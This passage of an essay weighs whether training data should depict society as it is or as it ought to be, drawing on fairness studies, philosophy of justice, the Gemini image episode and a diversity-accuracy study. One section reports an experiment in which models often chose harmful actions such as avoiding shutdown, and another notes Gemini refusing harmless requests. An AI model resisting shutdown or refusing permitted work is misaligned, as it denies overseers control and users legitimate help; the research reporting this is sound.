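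American law may also prevent milder corrections. Xiang describes two views of anti-discrimination law. One holds that it should stop institutions from classifying people by attributes such as race, and the other that it should undo the effects of past discrimination. The Supreme Court has moved toward the first view, most recently when it struck down affirmative action in admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. Xiang thinks that many technical methods for reducing bias could be found unlawful under the same reasoning, because they use race or sex explicitly. She objects that a model can still discriminate when these attributes are left out.

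### Do pictures of society change society?

Many arguments for altering data assume that people who see a fairer picture of society will think or act differently. Kay, Matuszek and Munson (2015) tested part of this assumption in *Unequal Representation and Gender Stereotypes in Image Search Results for Occupations*, though they changed search results rather than training data.

They first compared the top 100 Google image results for each of 45 occupations, downloaded in July 2013, with American labour statistics. The pictures followed the real proportions fairly closely but slightly exaggerated the imbalances. They also slightly underrepresented women overall, so an occupation with equal numbers of men and women would have about 45% women in its pictures. Some gaps were much larger. Langston (2015) reported that women made up 11% of the results for "CEO" but 27% of American chief executives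 (a broader group than the heads of the 500 largest companies).

For the experiment, the researchers asked Americans on Mechanical Turk, a website for small paid tasks, to estimate the percentage of women in various occupations. Two weeks later the participants saw a page of pictures for the same occupation, in which the researchers had set the proportion of women. They chose one picture for an imaginary business presentation and then estimated the percentage again. The following formula describes the results, with every quantity in percent:

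new estimate = 7.4 + 0.070 × women in the pictures + 0.803 × earlier estimate

Someone who first guessed 30% would be expected to guess 32.2% after seeing pictures with 10% women, and 35.0% after seeing pictures with 50% women. A 40-point change in the pictures therefore moves the estimate by 2.8 points. The paper describes the effect as a shift of about 7%, which readers could easily mistake for seven percentage points. The effect is 0.7 points for every 10-point change in the pictures, with an uncertainty range of about 0.2 to 1.2 points.

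Altered pictures did change beliefs, but only slightly, and the researchers measured the change immediately after people had seen them. They suggest that years of exposure might have a larger effect, as a theory about television predicts, but they did not test this or whether the pictures changed hiring or career choices. People's first estimates already tracked the labour statistics well, with the real percentages accounting for about 72% of the variation, so there was less error for altered pictures to correct.

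Changing the numbers of men and women in the pictures would also leave some stereotypes in place. The pictures tended to show whichever sex was rarer in an occupation as less professional, a pattern the researchers call the "sexy construction worker problem". In a separate test, people rated search results more highly when the pictures fitted the stereotype of the occupation, so a company that balances its results may at first make its product seem worse to users.

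Kay and colleagues write that a search engine could correct its results by either matching the real proportions of men and women in each occupation or showing both equally often. Only the second option would change the results toward an ideal, and for most occupations it would make viewers' estimates of the real proportions less accurate. The researchers do not say which option is better. In a University of Washington announcement (2015), Munson said he would feel better if designers were at least "making conscious choices".

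### Does altered training data change how a model behaves?

Even if altered data hardly affect the public, they might still affect the model. The clearest recent test is *Alignment Pretraining*, although it studied how text depicts AI systems, not social groups. The researchers trained four language models, each with 6.9 billion parameters, on about 550 billion word pieces. Two also received synthetic documents, such as news articles and science fiction, in which AI systems behaved either badly or well. These documents made up about 1% of the training text.

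The researchers then gave each model thousands of short scenarios with two possible actions, one of them harmful but tempting, such as avoiding shutdown. The synthetic documents covered situations similar to only some of the scenarios. The table shows how often each model chose the harmful action.

| Training text | Scenarios covered by the documents | Other scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
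| Web text with most discussion of AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Web text plus AI behaving badly | 51% | 40% |
| Web text plus AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

The improvement in scenarios that the documents did not cover suggests that the model learned more than a set of answers. The improvement also lasted after the researchers gave all the models the same later training in following instructions and avoiding harm. Even with an added instruction to behave well, the model trained on ordinary text chose the harmful action 34% of the time, compared with 9% for the model whose training included documents about AI behaving well. Adding the documents only in the last 1% of the initial training worked nearly as well as adding them throughout. Average scores on seven tests of general ability fell by 2 to 4 percentage points.

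The evidence is limited even on its own subject, because the models were small, the researchers trained each version only once, and choosing between two written options is much easier than acting well over a long task. The model trained on text about AI behaving badly also ended up better than the ordinary one after later training, a result the researchers can explain only tentatively.

Concluding that stories about women engineers would make a hiring model fairer requires a further inference. The test questions addressed the model as an AI, so text about AI systems gave it a pattern for its own behaviour, whereas text about women engineers describes other people and gives no direct example of how to judge them. The gender-swapping experiment by Trhlik and colleagues is more relevant and reduced measured bias, though in much smaller models.

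The helpful documents often showed an AI system considering the harmful action and rejecting it, while the filtered text used to train the other model contained hardly any such cases. If such examples also help with discrimination, which the study did not test, developers would do better to add accounts of employers who recognise unfair treatment and refuse to take part in it than to portray a world where it never happens, which would also be less honest.

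### Is this a well-meant deception?

After relabelling, the firm's records list ten women as hired whom it had rejected. Critics call this a falsehood, however good the motive. Xiang acknowledges that many people resist bias correction because they see it as tampering with the truth. She answers that every model is an approximation built on data that are also approximations, so developers should see the correction as repairing existing errors.

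Her example is an American health care algorithm that used the cost of a patient's care to estimate how much care the patient needed. Black patients received less care than equally sick white patients, so the algorithm rated their needs as lower. Correcting it brought the estimates closer to the truth. But this is measurement bias, where the same correction improves both accuracy and fairness. The reply doesn't cover historical bias, where the record is accurate and correcting it makes it less so.

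Xiang's argument, which separates prediction from decision, works better for those cases. A model that predicts who will be arrested again should reflect biased policing, because that bias affects who gets arrested. But a judge deciding who should stay in jail before trial has no reason to copy it. Similarly, if the firm uses its relabelled records only to score applicants, it is setting a standard for future decisions and makes no claim about the past.

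Supporters also propose disclosure. Bender and colleagues want the documentation of every dataset to state the goals, values and motives of the people who assembled it, and Prabhu and Birhane suggest a published "audit card" that lists a collection's aims and known faults. Disclosure would inform developers and regulators, but few people who see a generated picture of a surgeon will read the documentation of the model's training data.

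Disclosing a correction is harder for anyone who hopes to change public beliefs. Kay and colleagues showed each participant only one page of search results per occupation so that people would not notice the manipulation. The small shift they found therefore comes from people who did not know that somebody had chosen the proportions, and a label saying "we balanced these results" might reduce or remove it. The charge of deception is weak against a documented hiring model, but it is serious against a search engine or image generator whose operator wants to influence users without telling them.

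### Could a fairer picture weaken support for reform?

Some supporters of equality object that if half the chief executives in pictures are women, viewers may conclude that companies have solved the problem and lose interest in solving it. This objection holds only if altered pictures raise people's estimates of equality and higher estimates reduce their support for change. The image search experiment supports the first condition, though the effect was small, and it did not examine the second.

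Stereotyped pictures can also do harm. Kay and colleagues cite research in which people's beliefs about their abilities influenced the careers they pursued. A girl who sees pictures of women engineers may be more likely to become an engineer, even if the same pictures make an adult voter more complacent. These effects work in opposite directions, and the experiment measured neither.

Complacency among developers and officials may be the greater risk. Prabhu and Birhane, who want offensive labels removed, warn that a quick fix can hide a problem and give "a false sense of solution". Gonen and Goldberg found an example in word vectors, where the repairs were superficial. The same can happen in politics. After a public outcry over England's exam grades, the authorities raised students' marks to match their teachers' predictions. This quickly removed the algorithm's error but, as Wachter and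 colleagues note, did nothing about the inequalities that had held some schools back. The firm could make the same mistake if it reweighted its records, saw equal scores for men and women, and never asked why the local college had admitted so few women.

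## The case that no dataset is neutral, and what "correct" can still mean

Those who would leave the firm's records alone and those who would correct them both assume there is an unaltered dataset to start from. Rogers (2021), in *Changing the World by Changing the Data*, argues that language models have no such dataset. Somebody decided which text to collect, so the text reflects choices even if nobody thought about them.

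### A convenience sample is also a choice

A convenience sample is data that researchers use because it is easy to get, such as text from a web scrape. Rogers counts the decision to use one as curation. She contrasts it with how linguists built the British National Corpus, a collection meant to represent British English. They sampled many kinds of writing and speech, documented the sources and negotiated with publishers. A collection gathered only in London would be easier to make, but it would misrepresent the rest of the country. Anyone who trained a model on it and called the result "British English" would be choosing to count only London's English as British.

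A reviewer of Rogers's paper objected that today's collections are so large that they are now "the entire data universe" rather than samples. Rogers replies that people say and write a great deal that no collection contains. Some people are better able than others to protect their privacy or copyright, and platforms such as Facebook keep much of their text closed to outsiders, so a bigger scrape would have the same gaps.

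Rogers adds that models influence the language they learn from. People learn words and phrases partly by how often they encounter them, and machines now write much of what people read. By early 2021, OpenAI's GPT-3 was producing 4.5 billion words a day. People may also adapt their wording to what a system can process, and programs that grade essays or process applications favour language they handle well. She concludes that any mismatch between a widely used system and its users will change the world somehow, so the only question is how much thought to put into choosing the data.

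Her evidence for this influence is indirect. It comes from research on how people learn language, and she cites no measurements of whether language models have changed anyone's speech. In their image search experiment, Kay and colleagues did measure a similar effect, on beliefs about occupations, and found it small.

The conclusion also goes further than the argument supports. Two teams could think equally hard about their data and still disagree, with one matching the current population and the other showing a fairer society. Rogers's argument means a developer cannot escape responsibility by saying "we changed nothing", but it gives no reason to prefer any particular change.

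### The objection that there is no single correct answer

If curation means designing a world, someone has to choose that world's values, and neither linguistics nor social science has a ready answer. Rogers calls this objection entirely valid. Her example is discrimination by skin tone, which exists in both India and the United States. Skin tone stands for race in the United States, but for ethnicity, caste and class in India. A dataset balanced by American racial categories could therefore miss the groups that matter in India.

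She answers that the objection applies only to curation that imposes one set of values on everyone, which she also wants to avoid "at all costs". She sees a real danger of this when companies deploy language systems widely without stating the choices behind their data. An undocumented web scrape can impose one set of values as easily as a carefully designed dataset can.

She proposes creating many datasets, each documenting whom it represents and for what purpose. Some researchers would use convenience samples, and others would deliberately represent a world without racial prejudice. She accepts Goldberg's point that studying real language use requires text that nobody has cleaned up. Developers could announce their data policies, revise them as users' preferences change, and compete for a community's business by handling its language well.

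This works best for people who can choose between models. A historian can pick the collection that suits her question, but a job applicant at the firm can't pick the model that scores her, so a better dataset elsewhere doesn't help her. A small or poor community may also be too unprofitable for companies to compete over.

### One table, two opposite corrections

Even with full documentation, a dataset's values may not be true. For example, a college may want to select students for their perseverance but have only their answers to a questionnaire about it. Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016) put this problem into mathematical form in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*. They distinguish the "construct space", which contains the true attributes the college would like to base its decision on, from the "observed space", which contains what it can record. A third space contains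 the decisions.

In each space, a distance measures how different two people are for the purpose at hand. A fair procedure gives similar decisions to people whose true attributes are similar:

if distance(true attributes of x and y) ≤ ε, then distance(decisions about x and y) ≤ ε′

Here ε and ε′ are small numbers fixed in advance. The college can't check this condition, because it can't see the true attributes. It has to assume something about them, and Friedler and colleagues describe two possible assumptions:

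- "What you see is what you get" means that the recorded differences between people match the true ones, apart from a small error.
- "We're all equal" means that the true attributes have almost the same distribution in every group. Individuals still differ, but any large gap between groups in the records comes from the way somebody made the records.

Suppose a college has the test scores of ten past applicants from two groups, and it admitted two applicants from each group.

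| Group | Scores of admitted applicants | Scores of rejected applicants |
|---|---|---|
| A | 92, 82 | 72, 62, 52 |
| B | 80, 70 | 60, 50, 40 |

A developer who assumes that the scores are accurate ("what you see is what you get") will think the college made an error when it admitted an applicant from group B with 70 points and rejected one from group A with 72. She would swap these two applicants' labels before training a model, leaving three admissions from group A and one from group B.

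A developer who assumes that the groups are equal will conclude that the test understates group B by 12 points, because each score in group B is 12 points below its counterpart in group A. He adds 12 points to every score in group B, which turns the 70 into 82, and sees nothing wrong with the college's decisions. He has altered the data in favour of group B, while the other developer altered it in favour of group A, and both believe they are removing a bias.

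Friedler and colleagues prove that the two assumptions call for different procedures. If the scores are accurate, the college should treat applicants with similar scores similarly, and equalising the groups would be unfair. Even then, a yes-or-no decision has to separate some people who barely differ. If the scores understate one group, treating similar scores similarly carries the distortion into the decisions. Friedler and colleagues describe changing data before training as an attempt to reconstruct people's true attributes, assuming that the groups are equal.

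Evidence from outside the table can sometimes show which assumption is closer to the truth. Friedler and colleagues cite research that found verbal questions on the SAT, an American college admission test, worked differently for African-American students. This casts doubt on those scores as a measure of their ability. The college in the example could check whether the group B students it admitted with 80 and 70 points later do as well as the group A students it admitted with 92 and 82.

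But "we're all equal" can also mean that the groups do differ when they apply, and that the college should ignore the difference because it results from things outside the applicants' control, such as the quality of the local school. No such check can refute this reading. Friedler and colleagues note that a college might select for ability at admission, for potential at birth, or to even out differences between social classes. Following the economist John Roemer, they link the choice to the age after which people should be held responsible for their own efforts. The mathematics is the same under both readings, but a developer who adds 12 points because the test is faulty is correcting measurement bias, while one who adds them because the schools are unequal is altering the data toward an ideal.

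Often part of a gap is real and part is not. Yeom and Tschantz (2018), in *Discriminative but Not Discriminatory*, think that neither assumption is likely to hold exactly, and they introduce a number between 0 and 1, called α, for the part that is real:

true gap = α × recorded gap

If α is 0.5 for the firm's 40-point hiring gap, the true gap in qualifications is 20 points. Yeom and Tschantz also work out what happens when a developer guesses α wrongly. If the guess is too low, the model loses accuracy:

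highest possible accuracy = 1 − ½ × (true α − assumed α) × recorded gap

If the developer assumes that α is 0 and makes the model select men and women at equal rates, the model can correctly identify who is truly qualified at most 1 − ½ × 0.5 × 0.4 = 90% of the time, averaged over the two groups. If the developer instead guesses too high a value for α, the model can pass the corresponding fairness test and still show a larger gap than the true one.

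### Different causes, different remedies

*On the Societal Impact of Machine Learning*, the 2025 doctoral thesis of the computer scientist Joachim Baumann, examines what goes wrong when a developer mistakes measurement bias for historical bias or the reverse. The relevant chapter reprints a 2023 paper for which Baumann and four colleagues wrote a program that generates synthetic data. Because they chose the true values themselves, they could compare them with the recorded ones. Leaving out random variation, their model of a biased record is:

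recorded value = value without bias − (historical effect + measurement effect) × group

"Group" is 1 for members of the disadvantaged group and 0 for everyone else. The historical effect lowers a person's actual skills or income, while the measurement effect lowers only the recorded value. The records show only the sum of the two effects. In the college example, the 12 points could be entirely historical, entirely a fault of the test, or six of each. *ProbLog4Fairness* (2025), which builds on this model, notes that the two effects are mathematically equivalent when they act on the labels and uses a single number for both.

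Baumann and his colleagues then trained models on the synthetic data and tried several remedies without rewriting the training records. They either hid each person's group from the model or left the model unchanged and adjusted the score each group needed to pass.

In a simulation of college admissions, hiding each applicant's group from the model had different effects depending on what caused the gap between groups. When history had lowered students' actual skills, hiding the group changed nothing, because the test scores still carried the same information. When only the test was flawed, a model that knew each applicant's group could largely correct for the flaw by itself, so hiding the group made the model less accurate and created unfair gaps.

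In another simulation, bank clerks gave men more time to repay loans, so more men than women had a record of repayment although the men were no more creditworthy. A developer who tested a model against these records might conclude that it was accurate and fair when it was neither. Approving both sexes at equal rates removed this bias, and so did hiding the applicant's sex. But where women really were less able to repay, for example because of lower incomes, equal approval rates reduced accuracy. The clerks' bias could be removed completely because the simulation shifted every woman's record by the same amount. Baumann and his colleagues say the remedy would work less well against a more complicated bias.

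The thesis also shows how people who seem to disagree about a test can both be right. It draws on work that extends Friedler and colleagues' scheme with a space for people's potential. Two groups may have equal potential, develop unequal skills because of unequal treatment, and then take a test that measures those skills accurately. Someone who defends the test may be talking about the groups' skills, while someone who insists that the groups are equal is talking about their potential.

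The right response to the 12-point gap may therefore be better exam questions or better schools. *Private Accountability in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that structural remedies can raise complex political questions.

### When web data fail as a record of the world

Outside a simulation, researchers sometimes have an independent record good enough to check a dataset against. Age is well suited to this, because people agree on what it means and census officials ask about it. *Age and gender distortion in online media and large language models* (Guilbeault, Delecourt and Desikan, 2025) compares the ages of women and men online with American census figures. The census shows no clear age difference between women and men in the workforce from 2009 onwards, but in nearly 1.4 million pictures and videos from sources including Google, Wikipedia and YouTube, the women were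 consistently younger than the men.

The researchers matched 867 occupations from Google Images to the census, but they had to compare whole industries because no census figures give both age and gender for single occupations. In sales, services and production, women were older than men in every census year they examined, but Google's pictures showed the men as older. Across industries, the correlation between the age gaps in the pictures and in the census was only 0.13.

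Caliskan and colleagues had found a correlation of 0.90 between word associations from web text and the real share of women in 50 occupations. The two studies used different material and measures, so their numbers are not directly comparable. Still, they suggest that web data can be a good record of how many women do a job and a poor record of how old those women are. The accuracy of web data depends on the question.

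Whether a dataset is correct also depends on the population it is meant to represent. Among the celebrities pictured on the film website IMDb, whose true ages the researchers knew, the women were on average 6.5 years younger than the men. That gap may accurately reflect who becomes famous in film and television, but it would be an error to use those pictures to represent women in general.

The same pattern appears in language models. In June 2024 the researchers had ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) write 34,560 résumés for applicants with typically male or female names. On average, it made women 1.6 years younger than men in the same occupations and gave them 0.9 years less experience. When it scored résumés, it rated older applicants higher, and age helped men more than women. Young women scored higher than young men, so women were not at a disadvantage at every age. The researchers could not trace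 these results to particular training data, but nine other models trained on web text also associated women with youth.

Solène Delecourt, one of the researchers, called the online age gap a "statistical distortion of reality" in an article by Dylan Walsh for the University of California. According to Stanford (2025), the researchers also criticise companies for relying too much on simple filters. A filter judges items one at a time, so it misses an error that lies in the proportions. There is nothing false or offensive about a single picture of a 28-year-old woman who is a doctor. A developer could repair this sampling bias by giving pictures of older women more weight until the ages match the census, but would still have to decide whether American census figures are the right standard for a product people use worldwide.

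### Does it follow that any choice is as good as another?

Even if every dataset depends on somebody's choices, a dataset can still be wrong. Google PAIR's *Datasets Have Worldviews*, a 2022 interactive article by Dylan Baker, offers a simple way to test this. In its example, a model sorts drawings of shapes into shaded and unshaded and makes some mistakes. The developer wants to know whether the model is wrong more often on some kinds of shape, so she asks people to label each one as a circle, a triangle or a rectangle. Many shapes are none of these, so the labellers have to guess or write "other". Each way of grouping the shapes gives a different answer about where the model performs worst, and Baker concludes that there is no "view from nowhere".

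Yet the model gets the same shapes wrong under every grouping. The choice of categories affects which pattern of errors the developer can see, but not whether a given shape is shaded. Similarly, the firm could sort its applicants by sex, age or postcode and find a large gap in one case and none in another, but it would still have rejected 60 people.

Values can also enter through formulas that look technical. *Bias in Machine Learning* describes a test for picture collections that counts a label such as "cooking" as biased toward women if women appear in more than half of the pictures with that label. The test compares the pictures with an even split, not with the real share of women among people who cook. A developer who uses it without noticing this has adopted the even split as an ideal. However, anyone can check the share of women in the pictures by counting.

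In *Reasons, Values, Stakeholders*, a philosophical study of how AI systems should explain their decisions, Kasirzadeh (2021) holds that developers can't eliminate value judgements from such systems. Her main example is Nora, a competent applicant whom a hiring algorithm rejects. Choosing to measure different facts about Nora could have produced a different result. But Nora still wants a true explanation, not just a story that makes sense of her rejection. Rogers also relies on a factual standard when she says that Reddit users are not a representative sample of the general population.

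In *Science, Policy, and the Value-Free Ideal* (2009), the philosopher of science Heather Douglas explains how values and factual standards can coexist. She distinguishes two roles that values can play when people decide whether to accept a claim. In the indirect role, values help set how much evidence is enough, because mistakes have consequences. In the direct role, values are themselves the reason for accepting the claim, in place of evidence. Douglas allows the direct role when scientists choose what to study or reject an unethical method, but not when they decide what is true.

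Douglas had earlier discussed a case that closely resembles data labelling. Pathologists examining the same rat liver slides from a study of dioxin, a toxic chemical, disagreed about which showed tumours. She argued that the right way to classify a borderline slide depends partly on whether it would be worse to miss a danger or to regulate a harmless dose.

The firm faces a similar decision if it reviews old files to correct its labels. Suppose a reviewer thinks there is a 40% chance that a rejected woman was in fact qualified. How sure she needs to be before changing the label depends on the cost of each mistake:

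required probability = cost of wrongly changing the label / (cost of wrongly changing it + cost of wrongly leaving it)

If the two mistakes are equally bad, she should change the label only if the probability that it is wrong is at least 50%, so at 40% she should leave it alone. If wrongly leaving it is three times as bad as wrongly changing it, the threshold falls to 1 / (1 + 3) = 25%, and she should change it. Her values affect the threshold, but she still has to base the 40% on the evidence in the file. She would be replacing that evidence with her values if she raised the estimate to 90% because she wanted the data to contain more qualified women.

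Both assumptions that Friedler and colleagues describe can fail Douglas's test. A developer fails it if his only reason for believing that exam scores understate one group is that he hopes they do, or if his only reason for believing that the scores are accurate is that checking them would cost money. The view that a college should treat the groups as if they were equal is different, because it is a judgement about how to act, not a claim about the scores.

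The distinction is hard to enforce. A reviewer who considers one mistake 99 times as bad as the other needs a probability of only 1% to justify a label, and almost any file will meet that threshold. The firm would help by storing her probability estimate with the label, so that someone with different values could apply a different threshold. This documentation would be more specific than a general statement of the dataset's purpose.

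### Questions on which data can be wrong

Data can be plainly wrong about whether something happened, as the firm's relabelled records are, even if they are useful for training. Data can also be wrong about how common something is in a particular population at a particular time, as Google's pictures are about the ages of women who work in sales in the United States.

Data can be wrong even when nobody can look up the right answer. Yeom and Tschantz give the example of models that help American judges decide on sentences. The judge wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the records show only whether the authorities caught earlier defendants doing so. There is evidence that the police arrest Black Americans at a higher rate than white Americans for the same crime. The records can therefore be wrong about how many people in each group reoffended, which is a question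 of fact.

A label such as "qualified" or "toxic" can be wrong only relative to a definition. If a firm defines a qualified applicant as one who passes a certain exam, then a label that contradicts the exam result is wrong. Evidence could also show that the exam predicts job performance poorly. But if the firm's managers disagree about what good performance is, because one values speed and another values care, more data about the applicants won't settle the disagreement.

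Accuracy also can't settle what a dataset should include. Rogers mentions research in which GPT-2 reproduced personal contact details that had appeared on only a few web pages. The details may have been correct. Developers want a model to know some facts about presidents but not the same kind of facts about private citizens, and they can't find that rule in the data. Similarly, a search engine's designers can't learn from labour statistics whether their pictures of chief executives should match those statistics.

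## Whether an ideal society is the right target

Even if everyone agreed on the ideal society, data showing it might still be the wrong data for training a model. Suppose the firm's managers, staff and applicants all want a society in which men and women have the same opportunities and firms hire them at the same rate. A goal can be right and still be a poor guide to the next step, and some philosophers think this is true of ideal societies in general.

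Political philosophers distinguish between ideal and non-ideal theories of justice. Ideal theorists start by describing a perfectly just society and judge the actual one by how far it falls short. The best-known example is *A Theory of Justice* (1971) by the American philosopher John Rawls, which sets out principles for a society where nearly everyone does what justice requires. Non-ideal theorists start from actual injustices, look for their causes and treat ideals as hypotheses to test.

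Fazelpour and Lipton (2020), in *Algorithmic Fairness from a Non-ideal Perspective*, argue that most technical work on fair AI is ideal theory on a small scale. Researchers choose an ideal, usually some kind of equality between groups, and write a formula for the distance from it. They then change the data, the training or the output to reduce that distance. Fazelpour and Lipton cite Kamiran and Calders, who developed reweighing and relabelling, as an example of changing the data.

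### What the distance from an ideal leaves out

An ideal reveals only the injustices its authors thought of. Fazelpour and Lipton describe a judge who denies parole to every defendant, whatever the facts. The judge treats all groups equally, so comparing groups reveals no problem, yet each defendant has a right to a proper decision. Similarly, the firm could hire 40% of the men and 40% of the women by drawing lots, and its records would match the ideal. A standard that covers only sex and race also misses an employer who marks people down for their height when it doesn't affect the work.

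Measuring a gap also doesn't identify its cause. Fazelpour and Lipton compare two gaps in American higher education. The gap between white and Black students comes from well-documented discrimination. The gap between white and East Asian students appears to favour the Asian students, even though institutions have discriminated against them too. A formula that requires equal rates treats both gaps as the same fault. A developer who used it to even out admissions records would reduce the share of Asian students among those admitted, without repairing past discrimination against them.

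Closing one gap can open others. Suppose 30 of the firm's 50 male applicants are qualified but only 10 of its 50 female applicants are, because the local college long admitted few women. The firm has 40 places to fill and can tell who is qualified.

| | Hire everyone who is qualified | Hire 20 men and 20 women |
|---|---|---|
| Men hired / women hired | 60% / 20% | 40% / 40% |
| Qualified men hired / qualified women hired | 100% / 100% | 67% / 100% |
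| Hired men who are qualified / hired women who are qualified | 100% / 100% | 100% / 50% |

If the firm hires men and women at equal rates, it rejects ten qualified men and hires ten unqualified women. Mathematicians have proved that many fairness formulas conflict in this way when groups differ. Fazelpour and Lipton conclude that one decision-maker can't close all at once the gaps that many others have produced, not, as some people do, that fairness is impossible. An ideal society would have none of these gaps, so the firm can't learn from a description of it which gap to close first.

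The description also leaves open who should act. If the college caused the gap, perhaps the college should fix it, or perhaps the firm should help because it benefits from the college's graduates. Supporters of algorithmic reparation would want the firm to act in either case. Rawls's ideal is little help here because it assumes that nearly everybody already does their part.

### Equal records at an unchanged firm

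Reweighing makes the firm's records count as if it had hired 20 men and 20 women, but it doesn't change the firm's interviewers or how the local college chooses its students. Suppose the firm uses a model trained on the new records to choose 20 men and 20 women for interview, all of them qualified. If the interviewers accept every man but reject half of the women, as they did before, the firm hires 20 men and 10 women. That is better than 30 and 10, but the interviewers are as prejudiced as before. Silk (2024) makes a similar point about crime records in *Should AI Reflect Us as We Are*. Even after developers correct the data that biased policing produced, somebody still has to correct the policing.

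A correction can also harm some of the people it should help. Fazelpour and Lipton describe an experiment with real applications to a graduate programme in computer science. The researchers changed the training rather than the records, requiring the model to select men and women at equal rates without using their gender. The model did this by favouring applications that looked like women's, which raised scores in subfields with many women, such as human-computer interaction, and lowered them in subfields with few, such as machine learning. This put women in machine learning at a disadvantage, although the programme lacked women most in that subfield. If applicants learned of the pattern, women would also have a reason to avoid subfields with few women.

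Equal numbers across groups can also protect a company from further questions. Fazelpour and Lipton cite Pymetrics, a hiring company that advertised its system as "proven to be free of gender and ethnic bias". They say this claim rested on one test of equal selection rates.

### Following an ideal society's rules in the actual one

Fazelpour and Lipton take much of their argument from the philosopher Elizabeth Anderson's book *The Imperative of Integration* (2010). Her example is race-blind policy. Institutions have long treated people differently because of their race, and ignoring race now may leave the effects in place. Perhaps nobody in a perfectly just society would take account of race, and by that standard affirmative action looks unjust and abolishing it looks like the obvious remedy. But a description of the ideal can't show whether race-blind rules would lead to a race-blind society,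 because that is a question about cause and effect.

Data can lead to the same mistake. Suppose the earlier college, whose test understates group B's ability by 12 points, trains a model on synthetic records from a just society, where the test is fair. In these records, the applicants in each group score 92, 82, 72, 62 and 52, and the college admits the top two from each. The model learns to admit anyone who scores above about 77.

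The real applicants from group B still take the flawed test, and their best scores are 80 and 70. The model admits the applicant with 80 but rejects the one with 70, who is as able as the group A applicant it admits with 82. Training the model on data that shows perfect equality has led to unequal treatment, because the rule it learned is fair only when the test is fair.

Valentini, in *A Paradigm Shift in Theorizing about Justice?*, defends Rawls against this kind of criticism by arguing that his ideal consists of principles, not one fixed set of policies. His principle of fair equality of opportunity may require affirmative action in a prejudiced society and forbid it in a society without prejudice. This answers Anderson's example well, since the mistake there is copying a just society's policies instead of applying its principles.

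An ideal society is less helpful as a target for someone who trains a model on records of it, because the records show what people did but not the principle behind it. The college's model copied the cut-off score without learning why it was fair.

Anderson still sees a role for ideals. She wants people to start with a complaint, find its cause, and then propose an ideal as a possible solution, which they revise if it doesn't work. For the firm, the complaint might be that interviewers turn away qualified women. Equal hiring rates would then be one proposed solution, and the firm would have to check whether it worked.

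### Comparing the available options

The economist Amartya Sen objects to ideal theory because people making a choice need to compare their available options. In *The Idea of Justice* (2009), he argues that they can do this without first knowing what perfect justice requires. Kamm, in *Sen on Justice and Rights*, reports Sen's analogy that someone can judge a particular Picasso worse than a particular Van Gogh without any idea of the perfect picture.

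People also do not need to agree on a single principle of justice to recognize an injustice. In a talk at the Carnegie Council (2009), Sen described three children who all want the same flute. One is the only child who can play it, another has no other toys, and the third made it. Reasonable people may never agree on who should have the flute, but they can still agree that slavery is unjust and should end.

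Knowing the ideal is not enough to choose between options either. The firm could train its model on the original records, train it on reweighed ones, or have staff mark a work sample without seeing the applicant's name instead of using a model. Only reweighing makes the data look more like the ideal society. The anonymous work sample leaves the old records as unequal as before, but it might do the most for next year's applicants. If the firm judged these options by how closely the data resemble the ideal, it would favour reweighing without having compared the results.

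Sen's critics reply that comparisons still depend on ideals. Crooked Timber's *Amartya Sen’s Redundancy and Priority Claims in The Idea of Justice* (2010) describes a society that could become more just in the long run by sacrificing one generation. To decide whether that is acceptable, people need principles for weighing one kind of justice against another. Valentini adds that people need an account of full justice to tell when a society has achieved it. If the firm raised women's hiring rate from 20% to 30%, it could use an ideal to see that there was more to do. Sen could answer that the women it still rejects unfairly are reason enough to continue. Both sides can accept that the firm has to compare the effects of its options.

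### Google Gemini's historical pictures

In February 2024, users who asked Google's chatbot Gemini for pictures of Nazi soldiers in 1943 received pictures of people of several ethnicities in Nazi uniform (Silk). Gizmodo (2024) also reported pictures of Black Vikings and an apparent refusal to generate white people. Google stopped Gemini from generating pictures of people about three weeks after launching the feature.

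In *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*, Google senior vice president Raghavan (2024) gave two causes for the feature's errors. Google had tuned the feature to show a range of people, but the tuning "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range". The model had also become more cautious than Google intended and refused some harmless requests.

The reported cause was therefore tuning, not an altered dataset. Raghavan does not say whether the tuning involved further training, added instructions or both. The case is not evidence of what altering a dataset does, although it is often cited in arguments about training data.

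A reasonable target can produce bad results in some cases. Raghavan's examples of good uses are pictures of football players or of someone walking a dog. Such requests have many correct answers, and users around the world may want to see different kinds of people. But a request for German soldiers in 1943 refers to a particular army, which served a regime that persecuted people because of their race. A picture showing that army as racially mixed is inaccurate and hides the persecution from anyone who doesn't already know about it.

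### How much accuracy do requests for diversity cost?

Wan, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, measured this problem in two other image generators, DALL·E 3 and Stable Diffusion. They compiled 756 descriptions of groups in historical events, such as the Founding Fathers of the United States, 600 of them about race. They asked for a picture of each group, first without mentioning diversity and then with added words such as "from diverse racial groups". They changed only the request, not the models or their training data.

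A program then sorted the faces in each picture into seven racial categories, and the researchers compared the result with the historical record:

accuracy = (groups correctly shown + groups correctly left out) / 7

If everyone at an event was white and the picture shows white, Black and East Asian people, one of the seven groups is correctly shown and four are correctly left out, so the accuracy is 5/7, or 71%. The table gives averages for DALL·E 3 with one of the two wordings the researchers tried. The last column converts their diversity measure into a number of groups.

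| Request | Accuracy | Racial groups shown beyond those really involved |
|---|---|---|
| Historical group only | 64.9% | 1.3 |
| With a request for diversity | 56.6% | 2.0 |
| With a request for diversity and historical facts | 68.6% | 1.0 |

Asking for diversity lowered DALL·E 3's accuracy by about eight percentage points, and the other wording lowered it by nearly the same amount. Stable Diffusion's accuracy fell by three to five points. But DALL·E 3 was often wrong even without the request, so removing the request would not have made its historical images reliable.

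For the last row of the table, the researchers gave a language model relevant Wikipedia passages and had it add the facts to the request. The pictures were more accurate than those from the plain request, even though the expanded request still included the words asking for diversity. Telling the language model to "think step by step" without giving it the passages worked less well. Its output could correctly state that only men had taken part in an event and still include women in the plan for the picture.

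These figures are approximate because the program judged race from the appearance of generated faces, and GPT-4o labelled the historical facts. Two people who checked 100 of the race entries found 92.5% of the labels correct. Developers have since replaced both image generators, so the percentages don't describe current products. The experiment still counts against the idea that developers have to choose between diversity and accuracy, because supplying the facts reduced the conflict.

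### A word list that removed dialects

Altered training data can also miss its target, and users are less likely to notice because there may be no single absurd picture to complain about. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) examines one such case, the list of "bad" words that the creators of the Colossal Clean Crawled Corpus (C4) used to decide which pages to delete. The list was originally meant to keep such words out of a search engine's suggestions.

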